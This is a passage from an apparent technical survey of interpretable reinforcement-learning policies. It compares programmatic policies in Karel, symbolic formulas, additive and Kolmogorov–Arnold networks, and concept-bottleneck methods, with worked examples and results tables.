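HPRL solved every task in the older set (the first four rows and the two easy tasks), but did worse than the network on three of the four tasks in the harder set. On the key task, both program methods scored 0.50, the reward for picking up the key without delivering it. VIPER's decision trees, which Liu and colleagues tried only on the older set, scored 0.40 on the corners task and zero on the apartment task.

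A reader can follow each of HPRL's subprograms. In the corners task, the last one is the body of the loop above: walk to the wall, put down a marker, turn left. But HPRL can only place programs one after another, and can't wrap a loop around the whole sequence. Its best solution for putting a marker on every square has five nearly identical subprograms, with more than 60 commands in total and no loops, so composition made this policy longer without giving it more structure.

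Composing programs also extended the range of behavior less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues tested how well HPRL and LEAPS could reproduce the behavior of a given program. As program length rose from 25 to 100, HPRL's similarity score fell from 0.60 to 0.26, and LEAPS's fell from 0.59 to 0.13. HPRL scored twice as high on the longest programs but was still far from reproducing their behavior.

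A neural network selects each program in the sequence. It receives the grid as input before each choice, so it may select a different five programs if the walls or markers are elsewhere. A printed sequence therefore describes only one episode, and the policy also includes a network that nobody can read.

### A single program without a network

These tasks may not need a network. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, used hill climbing to search the programs directly instead of searching the vectors. Their algorithm starts with a random program and makes many variants, each by replacing a random part with a newly generated one. For instance, it might change "if there is a marker, pick it up and move" to "if there is a marker, pick it up and turn left". The algorithm then moves to a variant with a higher return, and it stops when no variant is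 better.

On the same ten tasks, this simple search consistently matched or beat both LEAPS and HPRL, even though it limited the size of its programs in the same way as LEAPS. Carvalho and colleagues found that a search among vectors is more likely than this one to get stuck on a mediocre program. HPRL's advantage over LEAPS is weak evidence for hierarchy, because a better search for one short program, readable from start to finish, performs at least as well.

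### A few programs used many times

The case for hierarchy is stronger when a task repeats the same subtasks hundreds of times. Lin and colleagues designed five such tasks, each taking more than 3,000 actions. In Seesaw, Karel fetches 64 markers from two rooms in turn. In Up-N-Down, it collects 100 loads from above and below a staircase. In Farmer, it fills a field with markers and clears it again ten times. In Inf-DoorKey, it moves around a circuit of four rooms, picking up markers in some and putting them down in others. In Inf-Harvester, it harvests markers that grow back as it works.

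HIPO first finds three or five programs for a task and then uses them as options. It searches for programs that earn a high return, differ from each other and work well together. To encourage variety, the search multiplies a program's score by σ(−s), where σ is the sigmoid function that gives the probabilities in a soft tree and s is the similarity between the program's vector and the closest one already chosen. A near-copy (s = 1) keeps 27 per cent of its score and an unrelated program (s = 0) keeps 50 per cent, so the near-copy needs almost twice the unrelated program's original score to be chosen ahead of it. To test how well programs work together, the search runs each candidate in random sequences with those already chosen.

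A neural network then takes the grid and the last program used as input, and either picks the next program or ends the episode. It can make up to 1,000 choices.

| Policy | Seesaw | Up-N-Down | Farmer | Inf-DoorKey | Inf-Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Option-critic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| HPRL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
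| One program, hill climbing | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| HIPO's programs, random order | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| HIPO | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

HIPO did best on every task except Inf-Harvester, where a single program did better. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison of the program methods with 32 training runs instead of five. HPRL had little chance of doing well, because five programs of at most 100 actions each cannot finish a task that takes thousands. The choice of programs also mattered. Searching for them without considering variety or fit gave a return of only 0.03 on Farmer.

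The paper reports that HIPO beat LEAPS and HPRL on eight of the ten older, shorter tasks, but its results table shows that HIPO beat HPRL on three, tied on six and lost on one.

### The network that chooses the order

The same programs were almost useless in random order, so much of HIPO's success depends on the network that orders them. The comparison may exaggerate the network's importance. If the random policy chose "stop" as often as any other option, its episodes would have ended after three to five programs on average, long before Karel could finish the task. Even so, a reader who knows the programs but not their order knows little about how the policy solves the task.

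The network also sees the whole grid, whereas a program can test only Karel's own square and three of its neighbors. The network, which nobody can read, is therefore likely to make any decision that requires an overview, such as which room to visit next. Lin and colleagues call their policy "only partially or locally interpretable" because a person can follow what happens once the network has picked a program, but not why it picked that program.

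In Inf-DoorKey, for example, the network took Karel through the four rooms by running programs 5, 3, 5, 3, 1, 4, 4, 2, 5, 4 and 5. Programs 1 and 5 can pick up markers, programs 3, 4 and 5 can put them down, and program 2 moves Karel between rooms. Whether program 5 picks up markers or puts them down depends on the room, so no short name would describe it well, even though every line of it is readable.

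Lin and colleagues tried to make the order readable by converting the network into a state machine, a table that lists which program follows which. The conversion sorts every possible input to the network into a limited number of codes. Inf-Harvester needed four codes and three programs, so its table has at most 12 entries, while Farmer needed 31 codes and five programs, so its table could have up to 155. The codes have names like O17, and a reader would have to study the grids behind each one to guess its meaning. Using fewer codes makes the table simpler but can lower the return. An ordering rule written in Karel, such as "if there is a marker here, run program 2", would avoid the unnamed codes, but Karel's few tests might not distinguish the rooms.

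### Program length and reading effort

Lin and colleagues also give a rough idea of how program length grows with the task. The six tasks in the oldest set take fewer than 200 steps, and a program of fewer than 45 tokens can solve each of them. The next four take up to 500 actions and need 45 to 120 tokens. For the tasks with more than 3,000 actions, HIPO uses three or five programs from a decoder trained on programs of up to 40 tokens, which suggests a total of no more than about 120 or 200 tokens. Reusing programs therefore keeps the total length short as episodes get longer. In one test, the same programs ran for 48,000 steps. But these totals leave out the network, just as the rule counts for NEXUS left out its neural skills.

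A shorter program is not always easier to follow. For the full field, the best LEAPS program is a list of nearly 40 commands without a loop, while HPRL's best has fewer than 20 commands inside two nested loops. The LEAPS program is easy to follow, but a reader has to trace Karel's turns on paper to find out which squares it visits and where it ends up under the HPRL program.

Where Karel ends up matters because the next program starts there. The four-corner routine relies on a wall to Karel's right. If an earlier program left Karel in the middle of the room, the same three steps would put a marker halfway along a wall, and in Liu and colleagues' version of the task a single misplaced marker reduces the return to zero. The need for a wall isn't written into the routine. In the options framework it would be part of a start condition, but HIPO lets any program start anywhere. Readers therefore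 have to check each program with every program that can follow it, including itself, which makes nine pairs for three programs and 25 for five.

Other programmatic methods limit size directly. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns scheduling programs whose conditions are weighted sums of concepts that people understand. It proves that deeper programs can represent stronger policies, and their size grows in proportion to their depth, whereas a full decision tree doubles its leaves with each level. The paper still limits depth to 4, following an earlier method, because large programs are hard for people to understand. *DiPRL* (2026) notes that its language has no loops, so on long tasks it may learn a readable program that performs poorly. It also acknowledges the need to check whether its programs are easier to understand.

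### Programs written by language models

The version of Karel's language that these experiments use has no variables or subroutines. A program cannot name "walk to the wall" and call it twice, which is one reason something outside the language handles the ordering. Expanding the language takes work because people have to choose suitable tests and actions for each new kind of task.

Language models can write policies in ordinary programming languages, where one function can call another by name. In principle, both levels of the hierarchy could be readable. A function's name might still be misleading, but its code would show what it does, unlike the weights of a neural skill.

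*InnateCoder* applies this idea to options. A language model may encode the fact that winning a real-time strategy game requires collecting resources, constructing buildings and training units, but it is too slow to control dozens of units during play. *InnateCoder* therefore has the model write programs in advance, which the agent uses as options. The paper tests the method on MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research.

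Other methods let a language model revise its programs. In an evolutionary search, the model proposes several policies, the computer tests them, and the better ones become the starting point for the next round. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) both take this approach.

In continuous control, unlike in Karel, a program must also contain the right numbers. A language model might correctly suggest pushing a cart with a force of aθ + bθ̇ to balance a pole but choose poor values for a and b. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) reports that earlier methods relied on the language model to choose these values, which often led to poor performance. Its method adds a numerical search that tunes the values while the language model works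 on the code. This tuning should not make a program harder to read, because it changes only the constants.

It is much less clear how well programs built from smaller programs would control a real robot. Liu and colleagues point out that Karel's actions always have the intended effect. A real robot's wheels can slip, so each program would have to handle whatever position the previous one left the robot in, and the extra checks would make every program longer.

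## Non-linear features written as short formulas

A single formula can sometimes replace a long list of rules. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle. It has to start braking when the distance falls below its stopping distance, v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is how strongly it can brake. With a = 5 m/s² and speeds up to 30 m/s, the stopping distance ranges from 0 to 90 metres. There are at least three ways to match this curve to within one metre:

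- With constant thresholds, such as "between 20 and 20.5 m/s, brake below 41 metres", each rule covers only two metres of the curve, so the policy needs 45 of them.
- With sloping lines, it needs four. The best line through a stretch of the curve L m/s wide is off by up to L²/80 metres, so one line can cover about 8.9 m/s.
- With the formula v²/10 itself, it needs one test.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use oblique trees instead of axis-aligned ones partly because sloping lines make the policy shorter. The formula is even shorter and is the easiest to adapt. For a wet road with a = 3, only one number in the formula changes, whereas the other two policies need all new thresholds or lines.

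A non-linear feature can make a policy easier to read. The braking formula does this because a reader knows both its form and its meaning. A method that searches for formulas can guarantee only the form, by limiting each formula to a few terms of a fixed kind, so someone still has to work out what the result means.

### Trees with curved tests

Dhebar, Deb and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees*, put such formulas into the tests of a decision tree. Each test compares a weighted sum

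w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + θ

with zero, where every B is a product of powers of the inputs, such as x₁²/x₃. The exponents are whole numbers from −3 to 3. A test can also take the absolute value of the sum and compare it with a limit, which selects a band of states.

The method copies a trained network with two nested searches. An outer evolutionary search proposes the exponents and favors formulas with few inputs. For each proposal, an inner search finds the weights that best separate the states by the network's action. Once the tree is complete, the researchers can cut off its lower levels and retune all the remaining weights together, this time to maximize the return.

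On three simple tasks, the trees had between one and three tests on average and did about as well as the original policies. But there is an obstacle to reading them. To avoid dividing by zero, the method rescales every input to lie between 1 and 2. If a hat marks a rescaled input, the braking rule d < v²/10 becomes

d̂ < v̂² − 2v̂ + 2

for distances up to 90 metres and speeds up to 30 m/s. The two rules are equivalent, but few people would recognise the second.

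One cart-pole tree shows how much this can hide. It has a single test, and pushes the cart left if

2.39 ≤ x̂/θ̂² + 3.5/ω̂² ≤ 5.06

and right otherwise, where x is the cart's position, θ the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity. The tree agreed with the network in 91 per cent of states and balanced the pole every time. Dhebar and colleagues explain it by looking at extreme cases. They conclude that it always pushes left when the pole is leaning and falling to the left as far as it did in the data, where θ̂ and ω̂ are both 1. This is not quite right. The middle expression is then x̂ + 3.5, which exceeds 5.06 if x̂ is above 1.56, so the policy pushes right when the cart is more than about 0.37 to the right of the centre. Even the people who found this short formula misread it.

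Near the upright position, the same test is much simpler than it looks. Replacing the curve with a straight line there gives roughly

3.04θ + ω > 0.1x

as the condition for pushing right. This is almost exactly the hand-written rule, 3θ + θ̇ > 0, with a small correction for the cart's position. The curved terms add little in the states that matter most, but they disguise a rule that an oblique tree would have shown directly.

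In another task, a car has to stay about 30 metres behind a second car whose speed changes at random. It can only accelerate or brake, both at 1 m/s². Its tree has two tests, and if the car was already accelerating, the second one decides. The car then continues to accelerate if

0.58d̂ ≥ 0.96/û³ + 1

where d is the gap and u is the relative velocity, which is negative when the gap is closing. Converted back to metres, this means that the gap must be at least 29 metres when the speeds are equal, 32 when the gap is closing at 2 m/s, 38 at 4 m/s and 49 at 6 m/s. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² needs v²/2 metres to lose a closing speed of v, so the ideal thresholds (if the front car keeps a steady speed) would be 30, 32, 38 and 48 metres. The search thus found something very close to the textbook braking rule, in a form that hides it. Most of these gaps are longer than any in the training data,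 however, so the match may be partly luck. After retuning, the tree's return was 179,700, compared with 173,800 for the network.

Lunar lander was harder. A tree with 26 tests landed in 93 per cent of episodes, about as often as the network. Keeping only the top four tests reduced this to 51 per cent, but retuning their weights raised it to 96 per cent. The return rose from 43 to 231, slightly below the network's 240 or so. A second run produced a different tree with four tests, and one of them looks like this:

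|−0.39·x̂/(v̂ₓ·l̂·r̂) − 0.96·l̂/ŷ − 0.12·l̂²/(x̂·ŷ) + 0.89| ≤ 0.80

Here x and y are the craft's position, vₓ is its horizontal velocity, and l and r indicate whether each leg is touching the ground. A reader can do the arithmetic in a minute or two, but a position divided by a velocity and by two leg contacts has no obvious meaning. Retuning can also leave a rule with terms that have almost no effect. In another test, it shrank one weight from 0.16 to 0.0013 but did not remove the term.

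Fidelity did not predict performance well here either. Trees trained to copy the lunar-lander network from ordinary recordings agreed with it in 82 per cent of test states and landed 48 per cent of the time. Trees of the same depth trained on equal numbers of examples of each action agreed with it in only 72 per cent of test states but landed 93 per cent of the time.

The largest task was a simulated arm with ten links, 20 inputs and one motor, which had to raise its tip to a given height. The trees succeeded in about 95 per cent of episodes and the network in 86 per cent. This says little about harder tasks, though, because simply applying a constant torque was enough. For an arm with five links, Dhebar and colleagues reduced the tree to a single test that succeeded 99 per cent of the time. The test compares the last joint's velocity with a threshold that depends on another joint's angle:

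ω̂ ≤ ∛(1.885 − 0.115/θ̂³)

But this threshold moves only from 1.21 to 1.23 as θ̂ goes from 1 to 2, so an ordinary test on one input would give nearly the same policy.

### Formulas that compute the action

Dhebar and colleagues' trees only handle discrete actions. When actions are continuous, a formula can compute the action itself. *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) introduced deep symbolic policy (DSP). A neural network writes formulas one symbol at a time, the computer tries each formula on the task, and the network learns from those with the highest returns. DSP can only look for one formula at a time, so if a robot has several motors, researchers first have to train an ordinary neural policy. That policy controls the other motors while DSP finds a formula for each motor in turn.

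*Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with gradient descent. Its method, ESPL, starts with a network whose units compute sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, products and quotients. Each connection has a probability of being kept, and a penalty on the sum of these probabilities gradually removes most connections. The remaining connections make up the formula. ESPL needs no neural policy to start from and uses thousands of times fewer environment steps than DSP.

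The table compares its formulas with the best of seven standard methods for training networks. The number of constants is a rough measure of length.

| Task | Formula | Constants | Return | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 17.17θ + 1.2θ̇ | 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mountain Car | 8.06 sin(9.73v − 0.18) + 1.26 | 4 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| Pendulum | −(4.27 cos θ + 0.62)(1.9 sin θ + 0.42θ̇) | 4 | −151.7 | −145.5 |
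| Lunar lander | Two formulas | 20 | 283.6 | 276.9 |
| Two-legged walker | Four formulas | 33 | 309.4 | 314.2 |
| Hopper | Three formulas | 41 | 2,442 | 2,744 |

Short formulas achieve returns competitive with those of networks on all six tasks, although their return on the hopper is 11 per cent lower. Their readability varies more. The cart-pole formula is linear, and the Mountain Car formula is nearly so. The car's velocity never exceeds 0.07, so the sine is almost linear over the range it covers, and the force is roughly 78v − 0.2 before the simulator limits it to between −1 and 1. This is the familiar policy of pushing in the direction of motion.

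The pendulum formula does need its product. The task is to swing a hanging rod up and balance it, and θ is the angle from upright. When the rod is upright, cos θ is 1 and the first factor is 4.89, so the motor pushes against any lean or motion. When the rod hangs down, cos θ is −1 and the first factor is −3.65. This flips the sign of the velocity term, so the motor pushes with the motion and builds up the swing. A reader can see from the formula that the first factor switches the motor between these two behaviors.

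The lunar lander's main engine has a similar formula:

(0.14 − 2.57v)(0.48 − 0.68 log(0.5h)) − 1.44

where h is the height and v the vertical velocity, negative when falling. In the standard simulator, the engine fires when this is above zero. At a height of 1 in the simulator's units, that happens when the craft is falling faster than about 0.53, and at a height of 0.1 when it is falling faster than about 0.17. With constant braking, the safe speed is proportional to the square root of the height, which would make it 3.2 times as high at the upper point, and the two speeds from the formula have nearly the same ratio. So this is roughly another braking rule. The formula for the side engines is much less clear. It includes the cosine of a sine of the horizontal position.

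The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, shows what happens when formulas get long. The formula for its third joint contains two almost identical exponentials, one above and one below a division line. It has approximately the form

(A + Beᶻ) / (C + Deᶻ)

where C and D are constants and A and B are weighted sums of one input. When z is very negative the result is about A/C, and when z is large it is about B/D, so the expression is a soft choice between two simple rules. A tree could have shown the choice as a test with two leaves. As a formula, it has 20 constants, and the reader has to find the gate.

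The printed formulas may not fully describe the policy. To keep training stable, ESPL replaces a quotient with zero unless its denominator is above a small positive limit, and it alters other operations in similar ways. If the final policy keeps these safeguards, an action calculated from the printed formula will sometimes differ from the one the policy takes.

In Guo and colleagues' comparison, formulas fitted by regression to copy a network did much worse, with returns of 47 on the hopper and −111 on the two-legged walker. Even a successful copy can behave differently from the original network. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found concise formulas for games such as Pong that sometimes performed better than the networks they came from, but the formulas and networks followed different paths from the same starting state. *Symbolic Policy Distillation for Interpretable Reinforcement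 Learning* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly studied whether copied policies keep their performance, and much less whether they stay faithful to the network.

### Larger tasks for symbolic policies

*Addressing Dimensional Scaling in Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Locomotion Policies* (Fransen, Bowden and Hadfield, 2025) tested far more actions than this. It used simulated walkers with between 2 and 128 legs and two joints per leg, so the largest has 256 actions. With up to eight legs, DSP did about as well as a network. Both covered a distance of more than 21 with two legs, but with 16 legs DSP covered 9.4 and the network 12.6. The paper gives no DSP results for more than 16 legs. The network's distance fell to 2.0 with 128 legs.

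Fransen and colleagues learned one formula for each type of joint and used it on every leg. Each leg applies the formulas to its own joint positions and to a shared rhythm, which it shifts by its own amount so that the legs don't all step together. A six-legged robot with three joints per leg would need three formulas instead of 18, and the 128-legged walker needs two. A new search procedure learns the formulas together, without needing a neural policy first. They report that this combination scales much further than earlier symbolic methods.

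As with cascades and Karel's programs, the policy stays short because it reuses its parts. This only works if the task repeats itself. Fransen and colleagues assume that legs behave alike in the same situation and move in a regular cycle when there are no obstacles. A robot with different kinds of limbs would need more formulas, and the reader would still have to understand how all the legs work together.

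Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested formulas on a working 5G mobile network, where the policy divides capacity between different kinds of traffic. Instead of raw measurements, the formulas use quantities that network operators have names for, such as "slice load" and "channel quality". The formulas achieved 78 per cent of the neural policy's reward. This loss is much larger than on most of the simulated tasks, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

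Starting from a formula that experts already know can make the result easier to read. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) studies a policy that decides how much of a share to hold in order to offset the risk of an option. The standard answer comes from the Black–Scholes formula, so the search only looks for a correction to add to it:

holding = Black–Scholes value + g(price, time, volatility)

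A reader then only has to understand how the policy departs from standard practice. However, the paper fits new formulas for each test year, so the correction is hard to treat as a stable explanation of how the policy trades. The formulas are also not consistently better than the network.

### One curve for each input

An additive model avoids long formulas by restricting how the inputs combine. Each input passes through its own curve, and the model adds up the results:

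action = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

The curves can have any shape. A reader finds the height of the curve on each input's plot and adds the heights. For example, the car's energy in Mountain Car is the sum of a curve for velocity and a curve for position.

The braking rule fits too, even though it multiplies and divides. If all the quantities are positive, d < v²/(2a) is equivalent to

log d − 2 log v + log a + log 2 < 0

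which has one curve for each of d, v and a. This works because the rule is only a test, so the policy needs to get the sign right and not the size.

Singh, Marouani and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trained an additive policy to divide internet traffic between a private line and the public internet. It has ten inputs, such as the load, delay and losses on each line, and one action between −1 (favor the public internet) and 1 (favor the private line). They trained the curves with PPO, then replaced each with a simple function such as a square and dropped the inputs that hardly mattered. One result was

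1.3 − 0.2L − (0.9ΔL + 1)²/3 − 0.4L_i + 3(10D_i + 0.6)²/32 − 30P_i/32

where L is the total load, ΔL is its recent change, and L_i, D_i and P_i are the load, delay and share of lost data on the public internet. With every input at zero, the action is about 1, so nearly all traffic starts on the private line. As the load grows, more of it moves to the public internet.

The more readable policies performed almost as well as the network in this task. Over 100 episodes, the average return was −6.28 for the network, −6.27 for the policy with curves and −6.31 for the formula, all with standard deviations of about 1.7. When Singh and colleagues trained the policies to minimize losses instead, the figures were −13.1, −13.3 and −13.6.

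The last term of the formula looks wrong because it sends more traffic to the public internet when that line is losing data. Singh and colleagues consider the effect negligible, but at the highest losses, about 15 per cent, it changes the action by 0.14, which is small but not negligible. A better defense of the term is that delay and losses tend to rise together. A delay of 0.1 seconds changes the action by 0.21 in the opposite direction, so a badly congested line still gets less traffic overall. Each curve shows the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same, which may rarely happen in practice. When inputs are correlated like this, training can also divide the effect between their curves in different ways without changing the policy much.

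A more basic limit of additive policies is that one input cannot change the effect of another. Raising the pendulum's velocity from 0 to 1 must change the torque by the same amount at every angle. In ESPL's formula, the same increase changes the torque by −2.05 when the rod is upright and by +1.53 when it hangs down, which an additive policy cannot reproduce with any choice of curves.

The usual remedy is to add terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. But ten inputs form 45 pairs, and the half-cheetah's 17 form 136, so the model has to leave most of them out. Another option is to add up yes-or-no rules, each of which can involve several inputs. Yang et al. (2026), in *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy made of such rules and report that it matched or beat representative methods in seven environments.

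### Stacked layers of curves

Singh and colleagues' policy is the simplest case of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN. An ordinary network has adjustable weights on its connections and a fixed non-linear function in each unit. In a KAN, each connection has its own adjustable curve, usually a spline (a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces), and each unit only adds its inputs. A KAN with one layer is an additive model, and adding layers passes the sums through further curves.

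The name comes from a theorem that two layers are enough. Any continuous function of n inputs can be written as

f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p ψ_qp(x_p) )

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, p runs from 1 to n, and every Φ and ψ is a curve with one input. Stacking therefore removes the limit on additive models. But for ten inputs, the expression contains 210 inner curves and 21 outer ones, and the theorem does not promise that any of them will be smooth or simple.

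Even a small stack is hard to read. Two layers can multiply two inputs by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

The first layer computes x + y and x − y, and the second applies a parabola to each and subtracts. All the curves are lines or parabolas, and each is easy to understand separately. But to see from the plots that the network is multiplying, a reader has to know the identity (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. A reader can't simplify the network by substitution either, because a stack of curves, unlike a stack of weighted sums, generally can't be reduced to a single layer.

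This is why Singh and colleagues used only one layer. They found that it performed about as well as an ordinary network with two layers of 64 units, so their task apparently did not need the extra flexibility. As an alternative, they fitted formulas to the actions of an ordinary network, with no restriction to sums of curves. One of these was

(2 − 8ΔL − 20D_p − 10P_i) / exp(L_i − U_i)

where D_p is the delay on the private line and U_i is how fully the public line is used. It is shorter than the additive formula and performed equally well. But it was harder to interpret, because the effect of every input above the line depends on the two below it. They also had to choose the best of several such formulas, some of which made little sense.

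Researchers have used KANs as policies for larger tasks, but mostly for reasons other than interpretability. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that they can perform as well as ordinary networks while using far fewer parameters. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) chose them because the policy has to capture the many non-linear interactions that affect a greenhouse's climate. The most demanding use cited in *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) is controlling a four-legged robot. The clearest example of a person reading a KAN policy is still Singh and colleagues' single-layer KAN.

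### Choosing terms from a list

The last approach fixes the possible terms in advance. Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024), in *SINDy-RL*, write a policy as a weighted sum of terms from a "dictionary", such as all the products of up to three inputs. Their method copies a trained network as follows:

1. It simulates episodes with a learned model of the environment, adds noise, and records the network's average action in each state.
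2. It calculates every term in the dictionary for every state.
3. It fits the weights by least squares, deletes the terms with small weights and fits the rest again, until no small weights are left.
4. It repeats the fit on random samples of the data, which gives a collection of slightly different formulas.

Each fit is an ordinary regression, so it is fast, unlike an evolutionary search or ESPL. Where the formulas in step 4 disagree, the data did not determine the policy well, and a reader knows not to rely on it there.

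On a task where a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, the formula performed about as well as the network and controlled the cart more smoothly. It had at most 55 weights, compared with the network's 4,674 parameters. Zolman and colleagues call the formula significantly more interpretable than the network even if it keeps all 55 terms, but this is a comparison of size, and a cubic polynomial in five inputs is still hard to understand at a glance.

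The method did worse on a problem from fluid mechanics, in which the policy rotates a cylinder in a flow to reduce drag. The network reduced drag by 8.7 per cent and the formula by only 3.7 per cent. The network had learned to switch abruptly between full power in one direction and full power in the other. The formula was a cubic polynomial, which cannot change that suddenly, so it gave weak rotation in a wide region where the network gave full power.

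A tree with a curved test would probably suit this policy better, because the two actions are constant and the difficult part is the boundary between them. Similarly, the formula in the braking rule gives the distance at which to brake, not how hard. A formula that outputs the action directly must describe both the boundary and the jump across it, while a formula used as a test only has to describe the boundary. However, non-linear tests are harder to verify automatically.

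A dictionary of polynomials contains v² but not v²/a, so it cannot express the braking rule exactly if the strength of the brakes is one of the inputs. A larger dictionary, however, makes it more likely that several formulas fit the same data. Between 25 and 30 m/s, for example, the line 5.5v − 75.3 stays within about 0.3 metres of v²/10, so a method fitted only to motorway driving might return either formula. At 10 m/s, the correct formula gives a stopping distance of 10 metres, but the line gives −20, so a car using the line would never brake at that speed.

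Long lists of possible terms are hard to avoid when there are many inputs. The swing-up task has five inputs, which give 55 terms of up to third degree, not counting the constant. The half-cheetah has 17, which give 1,139 terms for each of its six joints, and the humanoid has 67, which give 54,739 for each of its 21 actions. Fitting would remove most of these terms, but it has to start with all of them. Zolman and colleagues suggest compressing the inputs into a few new coordinates, possibly with a neural network, and using those in the formula. This would make the formula short again, but the new coordinates might not be quantities that anyone has a name for.

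## Readable rules over features computed by a neural network

A policy that plays a game from its screen receives thousands of pixel values. A test such as "pixel 4,012 is brighter than 0.3" would be easy to follow but would explain nothing, because a single pixel has almost no meaning. The usual compromise is to have a neural network turn the image into a few numbers and a tree or a formula use those numbers to choose the action.

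Lipton's warning about heavily processed inputs applies to this design. Lipton argues that the choice between a simple model and a deep network is often a choice between training that mathematicians understand and inputs that readers understand. A tree built on a network's features can lose both, because the features have no obvious meaning and come from a network whose training nobody can analyse. The policy is therefore readable only if someone knows what those features stand for.

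### Trees over unnamed numbers

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, left the numbers unnamed. They trained agents on two Atari games, with a network that compresses four frames of 84 by 84 pixels into 16 numbers, F1 to F16. They then recorded 1,000 episodes and fitted simple models that predict the agent's action from the 16 numbers. In one state of Ms. Pac-Man, the tree decides as follows:

1. F13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right.
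2. F7 is 0.00, which is at most 1.97, so go left.
3. F11 is 11.71, which is at most 20.08, so go left and take action 7.

Anyone can follow these steps, but F13 could be the distance to a ghost, the number of pellets nearby or a mixture of both. Qian and colleagues asked a language model to translate the decision into a reason that makes sense in the game. The model's explanation was that the agent took action 7 because F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs, which only repeats the tree. The researchers also calculated how much each number contributes to the agent's decisions. This shows which numbers matter but not what they measure, which the researchers list as a limitation.

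The table gives each copy's return as a percentage of the original network's. DQN and A2C are standard training algorithms, like PPO. The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because those agents always took the same action, so any model could copy them.

| Task and training algorithm | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | About 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
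| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | About 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | About 0 |
| Road Runner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | About 0 |
| Lunar lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Logistic regression has the same form as the linear policy for Mountain Car. Linear regression does badly because it treats the action number as a quantity. If actions 2 and 12 are equally good in some state, linear regression may well output action 7, which could be useless.

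The trees did very well on the Atari games, but these returns are for the full trees. Qian and colleagues cut the trees in the paper's diagrams to three levels for legibility.

In lunar lander, by contrast, the inputs are the usual eight physical quantities, so the trees have readable tests, such as one on vertical velocity. The results also show that higher fidelity does not guarantee a higher return. The tree copied from the DQN agent chose the same action as the network in 78 per cent of states, compared with 73 per cent for logistic regression, but its return was less than a quarter of logistic regression's. Logistic regression's return was about twice the network's, so at least some of the actions it chose differently must have been better.

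Researchers had already combined trees and networks more closely. Adaptive neural trees, from 2018, use small networks as tests and also place networks along the branches, so the features change from one level to the next. A reader would have to work out what the features mean again at each level.

### Training a network to output named quantities

A concept bottleneck gives the numbers names. The policy has the form

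action = f(g(s))

where s is the image, g is a network that outputs concepts such as "the door is open", and f chooses the action from the concepts alone. To make the outputs match their names, training combines two losses:

L = L_RL + λ·L_concept

The first term is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. The second measures how far the outputs are from the correct values, and λ sets the weight of this term. Someone or something has to supply those correct values, and an agent may visit millions of states during training.

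Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced this cost. Their method, LICORICE, repeats the following steps:

1. It runs the current policy and keeps a random selection of states, since consecutive frames are nearly identical.
2. It trains several concept networks on the labels collected so far and requests labels for the states where they disagree most.
3. It trains g on all the labels, then freezes it and trains f with PPO.

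Requesting labels over several rounds matters because an agent early in training rarely reaches the later parts of a task. On a version of cart-pole with image inputs, requesting all the labels in one round gave 53 per cent of the maximum return, compared with 100 per cent for the full method.

The table compares LICORICE with an earlier method that needs a label for every training state. With exact labels, both came close to the return of an agent that receives the true concepts. The last column shows LICORICE's return when GPT-4o supplied the labels, as a share of that agent's return.

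| Task | Concepts | Labelled states, earlier method | Labelled states, LICORICE | Return with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole from images | 4 | 4 million | 500 | Under 25% |
| Fetch a key and open a door | 12 | 4 million | 300 | 83% |
| Avoid moving obstacles | 11 | 1 million | 300 | 88% |
| Boxing | 8 | 15 million | 3,000 | Under 25% |
| Pong | 7 | 10 million | 5,000 | Under 25% |

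A person could label 300 states in an afternoon, although the exact labels in these experiments came from the simulators. GPT-4o got 13 per cent of the labels wrong in the obstacle task but 87 per cent in Pong, where positions have hundreds of possible values and estimating speeds requires several frames. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

LICORICE makes only the inputs to the decision readable. The second part, f, is still a neural network, so a reader knows that the policy uses the concept "the door is open" but not how.

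### Objects, relations and a tree

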